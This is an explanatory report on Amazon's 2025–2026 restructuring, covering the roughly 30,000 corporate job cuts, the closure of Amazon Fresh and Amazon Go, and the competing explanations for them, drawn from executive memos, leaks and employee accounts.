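# Amazon's 2025–2026 corporate restructuring, from the October layoffs to the closure of Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go

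## What Amazon announced, and the five explanations for it

Amazon is a Seattle company that runs an online shop and a large cloud-computing business. Between October 2025 and January 2026, it announced that it would cut about 30,000 office and technical jobs and close two grocery chains it had built itself, Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go. Amazon said it was doing well at the time, so employees, journalists and economists have proposed several explanations other than ordinary business trouble.

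Amazon announced the first round of cuts on Tuesday 28 October 2025, in a message to staff from Beth Galetti, its top human resources executive. She wrote that some areas would shrink and others would keep hiring, for an overall reduction of about 14,000 corporate roles. Fortune (2025) put that at about 4% of the corporate workforce. Galetti also wrote that the company expected to find more places to remove layers of management in 2026.

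Amazon made two further announcements on consecutive days in January 2026. On Tuesday 27 January it said that it would close all its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores and convert some of the sites to Whole Foods Market, the chain of more than 550 grocery stores that it bought in 2017. Amazon Fresh, which dated from 2020, had 58 stores, according to Fortune (2026). Its name survives as an online delivery service. Amazon developed Just Walk Out, a system of cameras and sensors that charges shoppers without a checkout, in its Go stores. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that on the night of 27 January the company also began telling customers that it was dropping Amazon One, which let people identify themselves by their palm.

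On the morning of Wednesday 28 January, Amazon published a second message from Galetti, announcing cuts to about 16,000 roles. She explained that many teams had settled their changes in October, while others had only now finished. According to Fortune, some of these corporate cuts followed from the previous day's store closures. Smaller cuts came later in 2026. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) reports the most recent, a December round of fewer than 1,000 jobs.

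The usual total of 30,000 is the sum of the figures for the two large rounds, which are not quite comparable. Galetti described the October figure as an overall reduction after hiring elsewhere, whereas in January she gave only the number of roles affected and said the company would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic.

### Amazon's businesses and its two workforces

Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, divides the company into three segments: North America, International and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The two geographic segments cover retail, advertising and subscriptions such as Prime. In retail, Amazon sells goods itself and charges outside sellers to use its site and warehouses. AWS rents computing power, storage and AI services to other organisations. Amazon also makes devices, including the Kindle reader and the Echo speaker,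 which runs its voice assistant, Alexa. Andy Jassy has been Amazon's chief executive since July 2021. Under him, Matthew Garman is chief executive of AWS and Douglas Herrington is chief executive of the worldwide stores business.

After the January announcement, employees of AWS, Alexa, Prime Video, devices, advertising and delivery said the cuts had reached their units, according to *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI and efficiency*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

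Amazon had about 1,576,000 employees at the end of 2025, excluding contractors and temporary workers, and most of them worked in warehouses and fulfilment centres. It had about 350,000 corporate employees, meaning office and technical staff, in early 2023, and GeekWire notes that Amazon has given no public figure since. About 50,000 corporate employees work in the Seattle region. The 30,000 jobs cut amount to less than 2% of Amazon's total workforce and roughly one in twelve of its corporate staff, but the second proportion relies on a count that was already more than two years old when the cuts began.

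The corporate totals do not cover Fresh and Go store workers, who belong to Amazon's larger workforce. Amazon said it was trying to find them other jobs in the company where possible, including in its warehouses and delivery network, but did not say how many were affected.

### The terms for corporate staff

Amazon calls the cuts role eliminations, meaning that it abolishes a job but the person who held it may move to another. In both rounds it gave most affected employees in the United States 90 days to look for a new role inside the company, and in October Galetti promised that recruiters would put internal candidates first. Those who didn't find a role, or chose not to look, would receive severance pay, help finding work elsewhere and health insurance benefits. Terms abroad varied with local law.

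Under the January notices, employees stopped working at once and lost normal access to the buildings, but kept full pay and benefits during the 90 days, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon axes 16,000 corporate roles worldwide* (2026), which drew on an email Business Insider obtained. The offer also included a year's free use of AWS Skill Builder, Amazon's online training service.

Fewer people may have left Amazon than the number of abolished roles suggests, because some found other jobs at the company. Many of the October group were probably also still on the payroll when Amazon counted its employees at the end of December, since the 90 days for someone given notice on 28 October ran until 26 January.

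### Five explanations and what each would lead one to expect

The five explanations are over-hiring, delayering, AI substitution, AI financing and exit from weak businesses. Several can hold at once, partly because they answer different questions. Over-hiring concerns how Amazon came to have more staff than it needed, while delayering and exit from weak businesses concern which jobs it chose to cut. AI substitution concerns how the work gets done afterwards, and AI financing concerns where the savings go. Four of the five would fit a manager who joined in 2021 to help run a chain of shops that has since closed, and whose former salary now goes towards computer chips. Jassy has combined two of the explanations by blaming pandemic over-hiring for the surplus layers of management, according to *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026).

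**Over-hiring** means that Amazon hired more staff in 2020–2022 than later demand required. Orders surged while the pandemic kept people at home, Amazon recruited to keep up, and then growth slowed. Nickelsburg interviewed Matt McClain, whom Amazon hired in 2020 to help forecast its staffing needs and laid off in the October round. In his view, the company hired the people it needed at the time and later needed fewer, above all in recruitment, where demand for staff collapses as soon as growth slows.

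If that explains the cuts in general, they should fall hardest on the teams that grew most in those years and on functions, like McClain's, that exist to support growth. Corporate headcount should have grown faster than the business during the pandemic, and the cuts should stop once it is back in line with the business. Any surplus from the pandemic must also have outlasted the 27,000 job cuts Amazon made in late 2022 and early 2023. *The Pulse*, Gergely's newsletter for software engineers, quotes Arne Knudson, who spent 18 years at Amazon and managed software developers there. He does not believe that the company would have kept unneeded people for three extra years.

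**Delayering** means removing levels of management between the chief executive and the people who do the work. A company cuts some managers' jobs and gives the remaining managers more people each. According to Gergely, Meta did this in early 2023 and most large technology companies followed. If delayering explains Amazon's layoffs, there should be more direct reports per manager afterwards and fewer levels of management. The cuts should also affect profitable divisions as much as struggling ones, since layers can build up in either.

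One test of the delayering explanation is whether managers made up a larger share of the cuts than of the staff. Gergely doubts the explanation partly because the October round removed more non-managers than managers, but almost any large layoff would do that, since managers are a minority of employees. Even if managers' share of the cuts was high, delayering would not explain the dismissal of engineers who manage nobody, so those cuts need a different explanation.

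**AI substitution** means cutting a job because AI tools now do its work, or because the company expects them to. These two cases require different evidence.

If AI has taken over the work, the company should have been using the tool before it cut the jobs, and those jobs should have consisted largely of tasks the tool performs. The remaining staff should also do as much work as before without help from contractors or new hires. Jack Dorsey made a similar claim in February 2026, when he cut 4,000 workers at Block, the financial technology company he co-founded. He said a much smaller team could do more with the tools Block was building, according to The Irish Times (2026).

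*AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics proposed for the whole economy. If AI were replacing labour on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster. The test works less well for a single company, because sales per employee rise after nearly every layoff, whatever the reason for it. The number of employees drops immediately, while sales do not. Better evidence would be the output of particular teams before and after they began using AI tools.

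In anticipated substitution, a company cuts jobs because it expects AI to take over the work later. Peter Cappelli, a professor of management at the Wharton School, told Lichtenberg that announcements of AI layoffs often turn out to be of this kind, with the employer writing that it expects AI to cover work the technology does not yet do. Evidence for this explanation would include forecasts from executives and pressure on the remaining staff to use AI to make up for missing colleagues. If the forecast proved wrong, the company might have to rehire. Productivity need not have risen before the cuts, so the Oxford Economics test cannot rule this explanation out. Oxford Economics also suspects that some employers blame AI for layoffs caused by past over-hiring because investors prefer that explanation. If so, an employer's attribution of layoffs to AI is weak evidence for either explanation.

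**AI financing** means cutting jobs to free money for data centres and chips. A company could do this even if AI tools had saved its staff no time. The software company Atlassian gave this reason in March 2026, when it said that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI", according to The Irish Times. In LeadDev's *Are Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta bankrolling AI with layoffs?* (2026), by contrast, an Amazon spokesperson denied that AI was the main driver of the company's cuts.

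If this explanation is right, the cuts should come when capital expenditure is growing faster than the cash available to pay for it. They should fall on expensive employees whether or not AI could do their jobs, and the savings should be large enough to matter. Gergely estimated the total pay of the 14,000 people in the October round at $2–4 billion. At that rate, 30,000 people would cost roughly $4–9 billion. LeadDev reports that Amazon plans about $200 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, so the savings would be between 2% and 4% of that.

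A looser form of the argument does not require the savings from layoffs to match the investment. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, told Nickelsburg that heavy investment puts technology companies under pressure to make cuts. Even a modest saving would relieve some of that pressure. But almost any layoff at a company building data centres would fit this version, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

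The order of layoffs and AI investment can sometimes distinguish AI financing from anticipated substitution. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) draws on hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies. Some of those companies dismissed staff before they invested, to free the capital. Others invested first, came under pressure to show a return, and cut headcount on the assumption that AI would make the remaining employees more efficient. This method is hard to apply to Amazon because the company was spending heavily on AI both before and after the cuts. By the time of the October round, it had put $11 billion into a single AI computing project.

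**Exit from weak businesses** means closing or shrinking operations that earn too little to justify keeping. Amazon explained the closure of its Fresh and Go shops in roughly these terms. If this is the cause, the job cuts should be concentrated in particular products and eliminate whole teams, including both engineers and managers. Amazon should also record an impairment, a reduction in the book value of assets that will not earn back their cost. It should keep hiring in the businesses it still believes in and make few cuts there.

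A company can also leave a business to help pay for AI. In January 2026, Meta cut 1,000 jobs from its metaverse division, which works on virtual worlds, while moving money towards AI devices, according to The Irish Times. A list of the teams that lost jobs would not show whether Meta gave up on the metaverse because the project was failing or because the company wanted the money for something else.

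Gergely himself prefers a different explanation for the October round. He suspects that Amazon, which sees what millions of households buy, expected American consumers to spend less and began saving early. If he is right, the retail side should have lost proportionally more jobs than AWS, and sales should have weakened afterward.

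## The reasons Amazon's executives gave

Amazon's executives mostly blamed the cuts on surplus layers of management, a complaint Jassy had set out in a memo to employees on 16 September 2024, 13 months before the first round. They did not mention weaker consumer spending.

### The 2024 memo on managers and office attendance

Jassy wrote that Amazon had hired many people over the previous six to eight years and had "understandably" added a lot of managers, which created more layers. As a result, he wrote, staff held meetings to prepare for other preparatory meetings before a decision was made. More managers felt they had to review each topic, and employees held back from making recommendations because they assumed the decision would be made elsewhere. He wrote that the people doing the work should be able to make most decisions quickly because most were "two-way doors", Amazon's term for choices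 it can easily reverse.

Jassy ordered every organisation under the s-team, Amazon's group of most senior executives, to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. From 2 January 2025, he also required corporate staff to work in the office five days a week, up from three, except during emergencies or illness or with a senior leader's approval. Fortune (2025) reported that a main reason for the office rule was his belief that new employees cannot learn the company's principles without watching colleagues practise them in person.

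The ratio target did not require layoffs. A unit with 100 managers and 600 individual contributors would need to raise its ratio from 6 to 6.9. It could dismiss about 13 managers, turn 12 of them into individual contributors, or keep them all and hire 90 more individual contributors. Morgan Stanley, the investment bank, seems to have had dismissals in mind when it estimated in a note to investors that up to 13,834 of Amazon's 105,770 managers, or 13%, could go. Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says the ‘Way to Get Ahead’ at Amazon* reports that the company instead met its goal by combining teams and moving some managers down a level. The only layoffs the article mentions from that period affected a few dozen people in communications and sustainability.

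Of the five explanations, the 2024 memo supports only delayering. Jassy described AI as one of several promising investments and said the company was already improving its costs. In late 2022, by contrast, he had attributed job cuts to a need to "streamline our costs", according to Fortune (2022). He also did not say in the 2024 memo that Amazon had mistakenly over-hired during the pandemic. The six to eight years of hiring began between 2016 and 2018, before the pandemic, and he treated the extra managers as a normal result of growth.

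### The June 2025 forecast

Jassy's memo of 17 June 2025 mostly describes what Amazon was doing with generative AI. He wrote that the company had built or was building more than 1,000 AI services and applications, including a new customer service chatbot and tools that nearly half a million sellers were using to write product listings. He expected the next advance to come from agents, which he defined as software systems that use AI to perform tasks for users or other systems.

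He wrote that as agents spread, Amazon would need fewer people in some of its current jobs and more in others. The net effect was hard to know, he said, but he expected efficiency gains from AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" within the next few years. Fortune (2025) led its report on the memo with that forecast.

Jassy expected AI to replace some workers, but he did not claim that it had already made anyone's work unnecessary. He gave no number and no list of jobs, and he described Amazon as "still at the relative beginning" with the technology.

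He also tied AI to his campaign against bureaucracy, writing that it would be a "substantial catalyst" for running Amazon like the world's largest start-up, an aim he had stated in the 2024 memo. He asked staff to work out how to get more done with "scrappier teams", and recalled the lean teams he had joined in 1997. He thought small teams were better anyway, and that AI would make them easier to run. This makes it harder to tell whether the later layoffs were meant to reduce bureaucracy or were made because AI was expected to do some of the work. An executive who merges two teams under one manager, expecting AI tools to take up some of the work, is acting for both reasons.

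### What Galetti told staff in October 2025

In her published memo of 28 October, Galetti presented the 14,000 job cuts as a continuation of the work Jassy had begun in 2024. She wrote that this work was already helping teams move faster, and that the new cuts would remove more layers and bureaucracy and shift resources towards Amazon's "biggest bets". This is the closest she came to mentioning AI financing in either of her memos, but she did not say what the bets were, and "resources" can mean people as well as money.

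Galetti then addressed why a company that was performing well would cut jobs. She wrote that the current generation of AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and was letting companies innovate much faster than before. She said Amazon therefore had to be leaner, with fewer layers, to move as quickly as possible.

In June, Jassy had said he expected AI to take over some of the work, so that Amazon would need fewer people. Galetti argued instead that companies must act faster because of AI, and that layers of management slow them down. That would give Amazon a reason to remove layers even if AI tools had not yet saved its own staff any time. But her reasoning supports a flatter organisation better than a smaller one, because a company can also respond to faster competition by hiring.

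Galetti also wrote in the memo that Amazon expected to "realize efficiency gains" in 2026, which Galetti said Jassy had discussed earlier in the year. She was probably referring to the forecast in his June memo, where he used the phrase "efficiency gains" about AI, though she did not say so.

Journalists interpreted her text differently. Computer Weekly's *Amazon links planned mass layoff to AI* (2025) reported her as saying that the company's AI investments had prompted and enabled the cuts, a stronger claim than any she made in it. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) linked the layoffs to both the June forecast and Jassy's campaign against bureaucracy. Chapman (2025), in *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market*, described a company increasing its spending on AI while cutting costs elsewhere, which is closer to the explanation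 that the layoffs helped pay for AI.

Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel said in a statement that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions", according to techyes' *Amazon job layoffs 2025 ai*. This leaves open the possibility that AI was the reason for a minority of the cuts, but Nantel did not specify any.

### What Jassy told investors two days later

On Amazon's quarterly earnings call on 30 October, Mark Mahaney of Evercore ISI, an investment bank, asked Jassy whether AI was making the company efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat. Jassy replied that the layoff announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and that the reason was culture (*AMZN Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

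Jassy used "culture" to mean the way Amazon makes decisions. He said that years of fast growth had added people, locations and types of business, and that the resulting layers of management had weakened what Amazon calls ownership, in which employees who do the work also take responsibility for decisions about it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, interpreted this to mean that the dismissed employees were a poor cultural fit, but Jassy's answer did not concern their attitudes or abilities. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) described a "hiring hangover" from the years after the pandemic, which is closer to what Jassy said. But he spoke only of growth over several years, and did not mention the pandemic or say that Amazon had hired people it did not need.

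He ended his answer by returning to technology, and wondered whether it had ever been so important to be lean, flat and fast, given the transformation under way. Galetti had told staff the same thing two days earlier. Both treated AI as a reason to hurry, and neither claimed that it was doing the work of the people who were leaving, though the start of his answer can seem to contradict her when read alone.

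His denial of a financial motive is harder to interpret. Amazon had just reported quarterly operating income of $17.4 billion, and revenue was up 12% on the year before. If Jassy meant that the company was not cutting jobs to repair poor results, the figures support him. But on the same call Brian Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, said that Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion in cash on capital expenditure in 2025 and more than that in 2026. A profitable company can still want savings to help pay for spending on that scale. Jassy did not address that possibility in his answer, and Mahaney had not asked about it.

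### The January 2026 interviews

Jassy gave two interviews at the World Economic Forum in Davos that came out on 20 January 2026, eight days before the second round of layoffs. One was with Jessica Lessin, editor-in-chief of the technology news site The Information. *Amazon slashes another 16,000 jobs* (Nickelsburg, 2026), a US public radio report, plays a recording from that interview. In it, Jassy said that a company that adds many people quickly almost always organises them with a lot of layers and managers. He complained of "the premeeting for the premeeting for the meeting", and of staff who no longer bring recommendations because they know the decision will come three meetings later. Nickelsburg also reports him saying that Amazon was not replacing the workers it had laid off with AI.

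Jassy's complaint about meetings is almost word for word the one in his 2024 memo. Since then Amazon had met its ratio target and announced 14,000 job cuts, and Galetti had told staff that the effort was showing results. Jassy may have been retelling how the problem arose. If he was describing Amazon as it stood in January, the 2024 measures had not solved the problem, and the October cuts were too recent to have had much effect. Researchers have studied whether delayering speeds up decisions at other companies.

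In this interview, Jassy blamed the layers on pandemic over-hiring, which neither he nor Galetti had done in a memo. The recorded passage is about hiring fast, which is a slightly different fault, because a company can need everyone it hires in a rush and still organise them badly.

In the other interview, Becky Quick of the business news channel CNBC (2026) recalled Jassy saying that the October cuts were not because of AI. Jassy agreed, this time without adding "not right now". He said AI would affect jobs over time but had not yet done so significantly. He expected Amazon to need fewer people in work such as coding, customer service, research and analytics, and to hire more in robotics, satellites and health care. He also said consumers were "pretty resilient", though they were hunting for bargains and hesitating over expensive items. That is weak support at best for Gergely's suspicion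 that Amazon was preparing for a fall in spending.

### Galetti's second memo

In her message of 28 January, published on the day of the second round of layoffs, Galetti again wrote of reducing layers, increasing ownership and removing bureaucracy. She did not mention AI. She no longer wrote of moving resources to the biggest bets, but said the company would keep hiring and investing in strategic areas. She also did not mention the grocery stores, whose closure Amazon had announced the day before. She did not give exit from weak businesses as a reason for the corporate cuts in either memo.

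She wrote that some teams had taken longer than others to settle their changes. If so, the two rounds were a single reduction that Amazon announced in two parts, and the reasons for the first should also apply to the second. She would then have had an innocent reason to leave the paragraph on AI out of the new memo, because she had already made the argument and the memo referred staff back to October.

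Galetti expected staff to ask whether Amazon would now announce broad reductions every few months. "That's not our plan," she wrote, adding that every team would continue to review how it worked and "make adjustments as appropriate". Her assurance covered only repeated broad reductions and described Amazon's intentions in January, so the smaller cuts to particular teams later in 2026 did not necessarily contradict it.

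### Whether the account changed

A reader who trusts the executives can reconcile all of these statements. Galetti wrote about layers and slow decisions in both memos, and Jassy raised them whenever he discussed the cuts, in terms he had already used in 2024, when AI was not part of the argument. The June forecast that AI would reduce the workforce concerned "the next few years", so it is consistent with Jassy's October statement that the cuts were not AI-driven "right now". Galetti's October paragraph fits too, because she used AI to explain why removing layers was urgent, as Jassy did on the call.

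A sceptic would start with the question Galetti put to herself. She could have answered it by citing excess management layers alone, since a prosperous company can have too many managers, but she cited AI. Amazon had also met its ratio target without mass layoffs, so delayering as Jassy defined it in 2024 did not require cutting 14,000 jobs. Something made the company go further, and the main new element in its leaders' statements between 2024 and the October layoffs was the June forecast about AI. After October, Nantel minimised AI's role and Galetti stopped mentioning it. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* contrasts the June forecast with the leaders' silence about AI when they made the cuts. That is accurate for the January memo but overlooks what Galetti wrote in October.

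The two readings differ on whether "AI-driven" includes cutting jobs because Amazon expected AI to replace them. If the term covers only jobs AI had already replaced, the denials are clear and nothing the executives said conflicts with them. If it also covers expected replacement, Jassy's "not right now" is ambiguous. He could have meant that AI played no part in the October decisions, or only that it had not yet replaced anyone, in which case Amazon might still have cut jobs with the June forecast in mind.

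Jassy continued to predict a smaller corporate workforce, but he changed the main reason he gave for it. In June 2025, he attributed the expected decline to efficiency gains from AI. When Quick asked him about that forecast in January, he said that "a lot of that" would come from Amazon's continuing effort to move quickly, and he treated AI as an additional influence.

By April he was emphasising what AI could do for a small team. In an excerpt Amazon published from his annual letter to shareholders, he described six engineers who used Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, to rebuild the software that runs AI models in Bedrock, an AWS service. They finished in 76 days. He estimated that the job might normally take 40 people about a year, which would mean the six engineers used roughly one thirtieth of the usual labour. That figure depends on his guess about the larger team, and he chose an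 example with "very skilled" engineers who were starting from scratch, so the project does not represent ordinary work at Amazon. He did not connect the example with the layoffs, though such a result could persuade a chief executive to plan for smaller teams.

On balance, the executives' explanation changed more in emphasis than in substance. They consistently said the cuts were meant to reduce layers of management, and they never said that AI had replaced the people who left. They were less consistent about how much their expectations of AI had influenced the decision.

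### Plans, promises and motives

Such statements are good evidence of what a company plans. Galetti forecast in October that there would be more layers to remove in 2026, and this came true within three months. That counts against the idea that the January layoffs were a reaction to a new event, such as a bad Christmas season.

The executives' statements also give people something to hold the company to, provided that someone can check them. The 15% target had a deadline, but only Amazon could count its managers. The June forecast could be tested against Amazon's corporate headcount, but the company has not published that figure since early 2023. Jassy's explanation on the earnings call carries some extra weight because US law penalises companies that materially mislead their investors. The call opened with a warning that forecasts might prove wrong, but his remark about October concerned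 a decision he had already made. Even so, an investor would find it very hard to prove that the reason was anything other than "culture".

The executives' statements are weakest as evidence of motive, because each audience gave them a reason to choose their words. Jassy had asked employees in June to experiment with AI whenever they could, and the remaining employees might have been less willing if Galetti had told them that AI was the reason 14,000 colleagues had just lost their jobs. It is also easier for departing employees to hear that the company is removing "layers" than that it is seeking "savings".

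Jassy had mixed incentives when he spoke to investors. Challenger told Nickelsburg that technology companies are under pressure to show that they have replaced some work with technology. Jassy could have claimed this when Mahaney asked about AI and headcount, but he did not. His denial that AI had replaced workers is more believable because he did not stand to gain from it. His denial of a financial motive is less believable, since he was about to spend more than $100 billion a year and had good reason not to sound short of cash. He was franker about the strain on cash in May 2026, when he told Jim Cramer of CNBC (2026) that AWS has to pay for land, power and chips six months to two years before it earns anything from them. He said fast growth would create "challenges in your free cash flow in the short term". In that interview he was defending about $200 billion of spending and did not mention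 the layoffs.

Politicians and officials were also paying attention. In the week of the October cuts, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US central bank, said that several large companies had cited AI as a reason for layoffs or hiring pauses and that he was watching this "very carefully", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In January, Quick asked Jassy about President Trump's insistence that consumers should not pay for the electricity that data centres use. Amazon needed public goodwill for its data centres, so it had little to gain by announcing that AI was eliminating office jobs.

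The restructuring may not have had a single motive. Galetti said that teams worked out their own changes and finished at different times. Jassy could have sincerely wanted fewer layers of management while one of his executives met that demand by closing a weak project and another by leaving work to AI tools that the team had only begun to use.

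## Leaked plans and employees' accounts

Anonymous people inside Amazon disclosed both rounds of cuts before the company announced them. Their October total was higher than Amazon's, and they were more willing than its executives to link the cuts to money.

### The reports before the October round

The first leak mainly concerned human resources. On 14 October 2025, *Amazon is planning a new wave of layoffs, sources say* (Del Rey, 2025) reported that the company was preparing to cut up to 15% of the division, which had more than 10,000 employees, including recruiters. Other units were likely to lose jobs too, but Del Rey could not establish how many. Amazon regularly sets its managers a target for "unregretted attrition", the percentage of staff it would not mind losing. Del Rey's sources said that people inside the company were discussing these cuts differently, which suggests that they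 were separate from the usual removal of weaker performers.

On Monday 27 October, the day before the announcement, Reuters reported that Amazon planned to cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs to reduce expenses and make up for over-hiring in the pandemic. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, who warned that the number could change as Amazon's financial priorities shifted, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon targets as many as 30,000 corporate job cuts, sources say* (2025). Bloomberg's *Amazon Plans to Cut Corporate Jobs Across Core Departments* (2025) used separate sources for the departments affected but credited the figure of 30,000 to Reuters, so the public evidence for that figure before the announcement came from the same three people.

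Two of the three said another reason for the size of the layoff was that the five-day office rule had not caused enough people to leave. Reuters also reported that Amazon was telling some employees who did not come in every day that they had resigned and would get no severance pay.

If those two people were right, Amazon wanted a certain number of employees to leave and did not much care whether they resigned or were dismissed. That fits over-hiring or a wish to save money better than it fits delayering, because employees who resign over a commute may not be managers, and their resignations do not remove a level of management. But the sources may have been describing how Amazon calculated the number of dismissals rather than why it wanted to shrink. A company cutting staff for any reason will subtract the resignations it expects before deciding how many people to dismiss.

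### The January leaks and Project Dawn

On 22 January 2026, two people told Reuters that Amazon would begin a second round of layoffs the following week. They expected it to be roughly as large as the first and to affect AWS, retail, Prime Video and human resources (*Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, sources say*, 2026). Amazon declined to comment. Six days later, in the week the sources had predicted, it announced 16,000 cuts, which was close to the size they expected.

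Amazon then accidentally disclosed the second round of layoffs. Late on Tuesday 27 January, some AWS employees received a calendar invitation for 5 a.m. Pacific time the next day, with the subject line "Send Project Dawn email". Business Insider's *Some Amazon employees get 'Project Dawn' calendar invitation discussing upcoming job cuts* reports that an assistant appeared to have sent it. The invitation contained a draft message from Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at AWS. She wrote that affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica had already been told, although Amazon had not yet told them. The Manila Times' *Amazon mistakenly alerts AWS employees to layoffs via early email* (2026) reports that she also referred to a post by Galetti that was not yet on the company's website.

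Aubrey called the cuts "a continuation of the work we've been doing for more than a year" and gave the same three aims as Galetti did the next morning. The BBC saw the leaked draft, and Nairobi Law Monthly republished the BBC's account. Aubrey wrote the draft for staff to read a few hours later, so it is evidence that executives had agreed on a message rather than a record of their private reasoning. "Project Dawn" could have referred to the January cuts alone or to the whole programme, so the name doesn't show whether the two rounds belonged together.

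### Whether the two rounds were one plan

Several news organisations reported the January cuts as the second half of a single plan. A Reuters story published by KSL said Amazon was "completing a plan for around 30,000". Engadget's *Amazon's latest round of layoffs will affect 16,000 workers* described 30,000 cuts as the reported goal from the start.

Amazon announced 14,000 cuts and then 16,000. Reuters had reported a total of "as many as 30,000" before either announcement, which suggests that both rounds were part of one plan. A former employee who lost a job in October told the BBC that staff broadly understood 30,000 to be the intended total and had expected another large round in January. However, this person may simply have read the Reuters report, in which case the BBC account is not independent evidence. "As many as 30,000" was also an upper limit, so any smaller total would have been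 consistent with the report.

Better evidence comes from people who told Bloomberg that managers could make their cuts in October or wait until the new year, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Prepares to Cut Thousands More Corporate Employees*. This implies that the cuts postponed to the new year had already been requested. It also explains the gap between the rounds, because the last months of the year are Amazon's busiest, and the company had split its layoffs around the holidays in 2022–23 as well. Galetti's statement that some teams "did not complete that work until now" is consistent with this account.

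None of this shows that Amazon had decided by October how many jobs to cut in January. It may have given each division a target and some freedom over when to meet it. Or it may have told divisions to look for savings and learned the total only after they had all reported back. Galetti's October forecast that Amazon would find "additional places" to remove layers seems to fit the second possibility better.

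An internal document from October with a target of only 14,000 job cuts would count against a single plan. So would evidence that the teams cut in January received their instructions after October, perhaps because of Christmas sales or a new budget, or that many of the teams that had finished their changes in October lost more people in January. Some of the January corporate cuts followed from the grocery store closures, so if Amazon decided on the closures after October, those jobs were not in the original plan and the match with 30,000 is partly coincidence. The date on which Amazon recorded severance costs is a separate way to check whether there was a single plan.

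Amazon most likely made one decision to shrink its corporate workforce, with a rough total in mind, and let its divisions carry it out on two dates. If so, the cause of the cuts was already present in the autumn of 2025. This does not help to choose among the five explanations, because any of them could have led to a decision by October.

### How Amazon gave notice

In October, Amazon told employees they were being laid off in an email sent to their personal addresses early on a Tuesday morning. "You are no longer required to perform work on Amazon's behalf," wrote Galetti, who signed it. She said that their employment would end after a "non-working period" and that they could speak to human resources by video call, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon will cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in AI push*. Amazon had asked managers of affected teams to take training the day before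 on how to talk to staff after the emails went out.

Amazon also sent some employees two text messages, one urging them to check their email before coming to the office and the other giving them a help desk to call if no email had arrived. According to Business Insider's *Amazon laid off some employees with early-morning text messages*, the company wanted to spare people a trip to an office where their badges no longer worked. Briefly's *6 laid-off Amazon workers share how they got the bad news* excerpts the account of one recipient who woke to a text at 6 a.m. and then could not log in to a work account.

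The non-working period began immediately, so laid-off employees had little chance to hand over unfinished work. Their former colleagues had to take it over or drop it. The executives said little about how those colleagues would manage.

### A workforce planner's account

The workforce planner whom Nickelsburg interviewed had joined Amazon in 2020 and was laid off in October. Three months later, he was still looking for a job. He said he was grateful for his time at the company and did not sound bitter.

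His layoff fits the over-hiring explanation, but its timing fits less well. Growth had slowed by late 2022, and he kept his job through the 27,000 cuts that followed. Either Amazon was slow to finish correcting its pandemic hiring, or something else prompted it to act in 2025. He could describe how demand for his work had changed, but he was not involved in deciding when to cut his job.

### Expecting AI to cover for smaller teams

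Two senior Amazon employees told Nickelsburg that when their teams shrink, managers now expect them to use AI to make up for the lost staff. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. They said managers use a dashboard to track how often people use the tools, and they expected usage to count in performance reviews. An Amazon spokesperson denied the last point, saying that leadership does not instruct managers to include AI use in evaluations.

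In their account, the team gets smaller first, and the remaining employees then look for ways to make AI do the missing work. We would expect this order under anticipated substitution, but also if Amazon had cut the jobs for an unrelated reason and its managers had then turned to whatever help was available.

Two people told Perloff (2026), for *How Amazon Tracks Employee AI Usage*, an article in The Information, that an internal system called Clarity records how often employees use AI tools and their office attendance. She also described a July 2025 memo from Matt Taddy, the vice president in charge of supply chain optimisation technology, the unit that works out how to deliver quickly at low cost. Taddy required every candidate for promotion in his unit to answer questions about AI, which only candidates for more senior posts had answered before. The memo, as reproduced in *Amazon Tracking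 Employee Usage of AI*, an online copy of the article, required candidates who were already managers to give examples of how they had used AI and "delivered results while reducing or not growing headcount".

Taddy sent this memo a month after Jassy forecast a smaller workforce and three months before the first layoffs. It is the clearest sign in these accounts that someone senior at Amazon connected AI with headcount beforehand, and it is a written document, not a recollection. However, it covers only one unit and concerns promotions, not dismissals. Taddy also wrote that he wanted promotions to reflect "impact, efficiency, execution and not org size". Managers who expect to rise by building large teams are part of the bureaucracy Jassy complained about, so the memo also supports delayering as an explanation for the layoffs.

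Amazon's denial may still be literally correct. Taddy asked what people had achieved with AI, not how often they used it, and a promotion assessment is not a regular performance review. Managers who can see usage figures and know what the chief executive wants may also consider those figures without being told to.

Bansal (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen anonymous current and former corporate employees for the Guardian article *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*. The newspaper saw one of the dashboards, and an engineer said some managers wanted at least 80% of their team to use AI tools every week. Most of what the employees described was work that AI had not made faster. A software developer called Dina in the article said she mainly repaired faulty code written by Kiro. Amazon laid her off days after the interview. A supply chain engineer found the tools helpful about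 one time in three. Another engineer, Denny, described a colleague who credited an AI agent with saving him a week. When Denny looked at the code, he found dozens of reviewer comments pointing out basic faults.

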